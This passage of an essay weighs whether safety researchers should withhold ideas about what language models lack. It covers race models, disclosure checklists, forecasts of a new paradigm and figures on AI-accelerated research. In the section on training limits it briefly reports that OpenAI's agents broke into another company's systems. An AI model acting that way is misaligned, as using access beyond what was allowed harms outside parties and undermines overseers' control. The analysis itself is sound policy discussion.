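where m is the "decisiveness" of the race, or how reliably better performance leads to victory. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20.

When states learn each other's capabilities, they may become more careful or less. States that find they are level have a lot to gain by cutting corners, while a state that finds it is far behind has little. Even in the paper's main example, where losing to the rival is nearly as bad as a disaster, m must be above about 6 for openness to be riskier than each state knowing only its own capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive in new fields, where progress depends heavily on luck, and more decisive near the end or when the technology improves on an existing one.

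The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, hoping the United States would give up. Instead, the Americans believed they were behind and rushed to build more missiles. When they learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

This result doesn't settle whether to publish what language models lack, because a missing mechanism would make whoever could use it more capable. In the model, states only learn how capable their rivals are, and no state's capability changes.

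The model is more relevant to the bare claim that language models are a dead end. If developers believed it, they might see less point in cutting corners for a small lead, which would be like lowering m. A working design might raise m by making the path to AGI clear. Both of these inferences go beyond the paper, which treats m as fixed and known to both sides. But Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress can make a race more dangerous. They gave excitement about language models as an example, citing experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. That example looks weaker after three more years of progress.

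Byrnes's scenario fits the model poorly because it involves thousands of possible competitors and a race that could go from highly uncertain to highly decisive within months. In a forum summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager advised readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, including their own.

### What to check before speaking

A researcher can't measure the chances in the estimate, but they can look for signs of whether each is high or low.

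| Question | Silence buys more time if | Silence buys less time if |
|---|---|---|
| Has a competent critic read the argument? | A critic who expects scaling to work couldn't break it | Nobody has tried, or a critic found a serious mistake |
| Is it already public? | A search of papers, talks and forums finds nothing close | Other people already say it in interviews |
| Could an engineer start work from it? | It describes an experiment to run | The engineer would still have to invent the mechanism |
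| Would developers listen? | The speaker is well known or has code that works | The speaker is unknown and has no results |
| What would it cost to try? | A few chips for a few weeks | A large company's data centre |
| How hard is it to find? | It takes an unusual mix of knowledge | Ordinary work on language models would reveal it |

One very low value can make silence almost worthless, even if all the others are high. The complaint that language models lack long-term memory fails several rows of the table, while a tested algorithm based on the cortex might meet every condition in the middle column. The cost row is less decisive than the others because a large company could still use an expensive design.

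People may overestimate the importance of their own ideas. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, propose a procedure for biological research that includes independent review. Researchers rate the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales, and the combined rating puts the project into one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. Low-risk work goes ahead without restriction, riskier work may continue with limits on publishing its methods or data, and the most dangerous work may stop.

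The procedure comes from the research organisation RAND and has not been peer-reviewed. An AI theorist who posts on a forum has no institution to run it, but could still ask someone else to fill in the table.

### Between publishing and silence

A researcher can often publish what an idea means for safety without publishing the mechanism. Byrnes does this when he warns that an AI which keeps learning may fail to understand something during a safety test and work it out later. Testers can respond by repeating their tests after release, or by limiting what a system can learn between tests, without knowing how it learns. Developers couldn't build such a system from the warning alone.

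Safety work is harder to separate from work that makes AI more capable when it aims to understand how a system works. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes how research into the inner workings of neural networks contributed to a new design for language models. Its author doubted that the work would bring AGI much closer, but took it as evidence that understanding AI better can also make it more capable. He suggested sharing such research in less risky ways than publication.

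Telling only trusted colleagues is one such way, and American physicists did this with their fission papers during the war. Suppose a researcher shows the working design to ten people, and each has a 2% chance of leaking it. The chance of a leak is 18%, so the expected loss is about 16 days instead of three months. Those ten people can look for mistakes and start on the safety problems. Conjecture designed its restrictions mainly to prevent accidental leaks and left protection against spies to other policies, so a researcher with a very valuable design would need that protection too.

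The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes something similar for tests of AI's biological abilities. The Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, would keep some findings private and share others only within networks of trusted experts. It would share information more widely only with high confidence that doing so was safe.

Withholding part of a design lowers risk only if that part is hard to reconstruct. In 2019 OpenAI described its language model GPT-2 but at first held back the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version, partly to show that withholding the model was futile. A researcher who publishes a mechanism but keeps the code may likewise delay others only by the time a good student needs to write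 it.

If developers are likely to find and publish the idea well before AGI, a safety researcher can also wait, and work on something else until they do. The researcher could write the safety analysis in advance, show it to a few critics, and release it on the day the idea becomes public.

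## What follows if scaling keeps working

If a researcher keeps quiet about what they think language models lack, the amount of time this gains depends on how the models develop. The models might reach AGI without the missing ingredient, or become good enough at research to find it themselves. They might also stop improving, which would leave developers looking for something else.

### Language models reach AGI without help

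If ordinary improvements to language models turn out to be enough to reach AGI, then whatever Byrnes and others think the models lack was either not missing or not needed. In that case, keeping quiet about it did not delay developers.

There is one exception, because a person can be wrong that language models will fall short and still be right about another design. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes allowed that there may be several routes to transformative AI, in which case what matters is which comes first. Suppose language models reach AGI in 2032, but a brain-like algorithm published in 2026 would have got there in 2029. Keeping the algorithm private would have delayed AGI by three years. Withholding information has this effect only when the information is a mechanism or a working design, because being told that language models lack something they don't need wouldn't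 help anyone reach AGI sooner.

The main harm of silence in this future is that some safety research is aimed at the wrong systems. If 50 of the 1,000 people in our earlier example spent five years preparing for a successor that never came, they would lose 250 person-years. Silence would account for only part of that loss, the years spent by people who would have changed course if a critic had been able to show them the mistake. Others would have made the same choice after an open debate, and it can be sensible to prepare for something that doesn't happen. Some of the work would also apply to language models. Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 1* that pessimists about language models may expect future models to be dangerous for some of the same reasons that he fears brain-like AI.

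If scaling keeps working, speaking could also do harm by persuading people that language models will never be dangerous. Ruthenis considered this before publishing a 2026 post arguing that current methods are not "the endgame". He worried that it might be better to let people panic while there was a chance of passing drastic regulation, and that AI companies might lose confidence in their approach and start looking for new ideas. He decided to "err on the side of candor".

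Only the second worry is about an information hazard. The first is a reason to hide a reassuring belief for political effect, and anyone who found out that safety researchers had done this would be right to trust them less.

### Language models find the missing idea

In the same post, Ruthenis asked whether a system that can't become AGI could still invent one that can. He accepted that reinforcement learning can make language models superhuman at tasks whose results a computer can check, including many of the experiments AI researchers run today. But a model that is very good at improving language models in the usual ways would only help developers reach the limits of language models sooner. Going beyond those limits would take a new kind of idea, and Ruthenis looked to mathematics for signs that models can produce one.

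He thought all the mathematics AI had produced so far was "conceptually stale", including OpenAI's claimed result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In his view, the model had combined known pieces by known methods, in a construction too laborious for any human. If this limitation lasts, models will acquire better research judgement only as fast as companies can hire scientists to teach it, and will level off at about the standard of the best people. But if more training leads to new concepts in mathematics, it may do so in AI research too. A model would then need only enough judgement about AI to design a successor with good judgement about everything else.

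Ruthenis leans towards thinking the limitation is real. New concepts can be small, so he would have expected a model to produce a minor one before something as big as the Navier–Stokes result. His argument is reasonable but not strong evidence, because it relies on early impressions of what counts as a new concept.

Byrnes agreed in the comments and suggested a way to tell. Mathematicians may need weeks or months to absorb a great mathematician's original work, but he thought those with the right background could understand the AI results immediately. Another commenter proposed training a model on data with no trace of general relativity, then giving it one textbook on the subject and asking it to do the work of a competent graduate research assistant. Either test could give some warning before a model invented a new kind of AI.

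Byrnes expects language models to help find the next paradigm only in the way other research software does. In *Foom & Doom 1* he added that he wasn't sure he would care if they did discover it themselves, since most safety researchers already work on the period before the change and he works on what comes after. That is a fair defence of his research, but it doesn't support his case for silence, because keeping an idea private delays the next paradigm only until someone or something else finds the idea.

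AI companies have published figures on how much of their research AI now does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that, by Anthropic's rating, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and Anthropic said Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work it measured. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, but that high-level planning was still a minimal part of what the agents produced.

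These figures describe work on language models, and Claude could lead 90% of that work without ever looking for a different paradigm. Evidence about judgement is more relevant, but it is limited. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic asked models what to do next in 129 cases where a researcher had gone off course. Its best model's suggestion beat the researcher's 64% of the time, but Anthropic had chosen cases where the researcher's decision left room for improvement, and another copy of Claude was the judge. Anthropic called it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures can produce a model that chooses the right problems.

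Models may therefore be able to test ideas well before they can come up with them, and these two abilities would have opposite effects on how much silence delays progress. Gao argued against secrecy on the grounds that researchers have plenty of ideas but rarely know which are correct. If an agent can test an unfashionable proposal overnight, a company no longer has to assign a team to it, and an idea in a stranger's post is much more likely to be tried. Withholding a good idea would then delay progress more than it does now, until agents can also come up with such ideas, when it would make very little difference.

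We can estimate how quickly the value would fall. Suppose people independently have some rare insight about once a decade. Then there is an even chance somebody else will have it within seven years. If AI makes the search 1.9 times as fast, that period falls to under four years. If the speed of the search instead doubles every year from now on, the period falls to about two and a half years.

METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and found that its models' benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly to people using it as a research assistant. The figure measures only progress on benchmarks, and nobody has measured whether AI has sped up the search for a new paradigm.

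Anthropic also kept quiet about part of this, for a reason similar to Byrnes's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said explaining what drove the acceleration "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also cited commercial sensitivity and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

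Unlike Byrnes's readers, the public at least has the judgment of METR, an independent reviewer that saw the evidence and found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the need for a new idea would be one such bottleneck. Anthropic can still use the redacted analysis, as a company can use any trade secret.

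### Scaling stalls

In May 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that a stall in scaling would not delay AGI for long. Companies have no reason to risk money on a new paradigm while more computing power still improves language models. If that stops, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they try the proposals they already have, after which progress would resume where it left off. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up. They have the computing power now, so a paradigm invented in 2030 could get enough of it almost immediately.

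Alexander was arguing against complacency and didn't discuss secrecy, but his argument should worry anyone who has published a diagnosis of what language models lack. Developers ignore the diagnosis while scaling works, and after several years the researcher may reasonably conclude that publishing it was harmless and that people like Byrnes are worrying about nothing. If scaling then stalls, companies will go through the work they ignored, so silence is most valuable at that point, even though it will have seemed pointless for years.

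A researcher deciding whether to publish today should allow for the possibility that scaling will stall. If developers have a 2% chance of acting on an unfashionable idea while scaling works and a 60% chance after a stall, then a 25% chance of a stall makes the overall chance that they act on it 16.5%, about eight times the chance while scaling works. A researcher who keeps quiet now can still publish later, but publishing can't be undone if scaling stalls.

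However, if Alexander is right that a good proposal is already public, publishing another will make little difference, because the companies would find the good one in a few months anyway. Withholding an idea delays AGI by years only if none of the public proposals works. Those proposals already include labels such as "long-term memory" but, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell, no tested algorithm based on the cortex.

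Developers' response to a stall would also depend on its cause. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic considered it possible, though unlikely, that more computing power and data would not produce the judgement of a great researcher, and that developers might need a replacement for the transformer. It also described a possible shortage of chips or electricity. That would send developers looking for methods that use less computing power, and Byrnes expects AI of that kind. There may also be no visible stall. If language models keep getting better at the wrong things, as chess programs do, companies could go on scaling them and leave the alternatives to researchers with toy models.

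How soon might a new paradigm come? Alexander used a rule called Lindy's Law, which treats today as a random moment in the gap between two advances. There is a 25% chance that a random moment falls in the last quarter of the gap. The transformer is nine years old, and if nine years is at least three quarters of the gap, no more than three years remain. In general, if the last advance was t years ago, the chance of another within x years is

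P = x / (t + x)

The rule therefore gives a 25% chance of an advance as important as the transformer within three years, and a 50% chance within nine. Its weakness is that the result depends on which past advance we start from. Here is the same calculation for four landmarks on Alexander's list.

| Last comparable advance | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
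| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

Alexander starts from the transformer or deep learning because he expects AGI to use deep learning too. In 2023 Byrnes thought AGI would most likely not use deep networks, which would put him in the bottom row or further back. But in 2025 he guessed that AGI was "probably 5–25 years" away, so he evidently doesn't think we can learn much from the age of the last advance.

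The rule also uses no information about AI except a date. Alexander argues that the growing number of researchers, and eventually AI's own contributions, should make the next advance come sooner than the rule predicts. That may be true, but an advance as big as the transformer might not be the one AGI requires. The rule is a good reason to doubt that a new paradigm must be many decades away, but it is not much use for more precise forecasts.

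A short wait would make silence more harmful as well as more valuable. Byrnes thinks people need to solve the safety problem while the next paradigm still looks irrelevant. If companies could adopt it within months of a stall, safety researchers who had never heard of it would have only those months to prepare.

### Do limits on training push effort into algorithms?

Governments and companies may also cause a stall deliberately. In 2023 Byrnes thought a pause on training larger models was probably good if AGI would come from something close to existing language models. If AGI would come from something else, he worried that a pause would push researchers into work on algorithms.

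A rule that limits the size of a training run might lead companies to do more research on new algorithms, because they would keep all their chips. A company that can't use 10²⁷ calculations to train one model could run a thousand experiments of 10²⁴ each, and researchers use small experiments to try out new algorithms. A limit on total computing power would leave less room for these experiments.

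Events in 2026 provide a small test. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August it restricted its Astra models to more secure environments. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed, computing power fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2% for other models. The rise offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

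So effort did shift, but to other OpenAI models rather than to a new paradigm. OpenAI concluded that computing power will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses" when new controls arrive, and it had heard from researchers who were doing this. This evidence covers only one week at one company, and OpenAI didn't report how much of the work tested new algorithms. The result supports Byrnes's view that people keep working when a rule blocks one project, but not his view about what they work on instead.

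The wider calls to slow down provide even less evidence, because no general limit followed and Anthropic kept training new models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that Anthropic asked in June for a global mechanism that could verifiably slow or pause frontier development. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI urged a slower pace and President Trump rejected the idea of new rules.

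METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. Progress can evidently speed up for other reasons, so a limit on the size of training runs might achieve less than its supporters hope, which supports Byrnes's objection to a pause. But METR thought AI assistance was the main cause, and the best assistants come from large training runs. If such assistants matter more than Byrnes expects, a limit on training would also slow the search for new algorithms, which would weaken his objection.

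Better evidence may come from figures the companies publish themselves. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic began reporting how it divides its computing power, and said it would expect the figures to shift if developers coordinated on pacing. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety. If a future agreement limits training, later figures could show whether the freed capacity goes to safety or to making models more capable. These figures would not cover the people Byrnes worries about most, who need hardly any computing power and don't work at these companies.

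### The value and cost of silence in each future

| Future | Value of silence | Cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Language models reach AGI without help | None, unless the withheld idea was a faster route | Some safety researchers prepare for the wrong systems |
| Language models find the missing paradigm | May rise while AI can test ideas but not originate them, then falls to almost nothing | People know little about the successor when it arrives |
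| Scaling stalls | Highest, if no public proposal works | Safety researchers may have only months to prepare |
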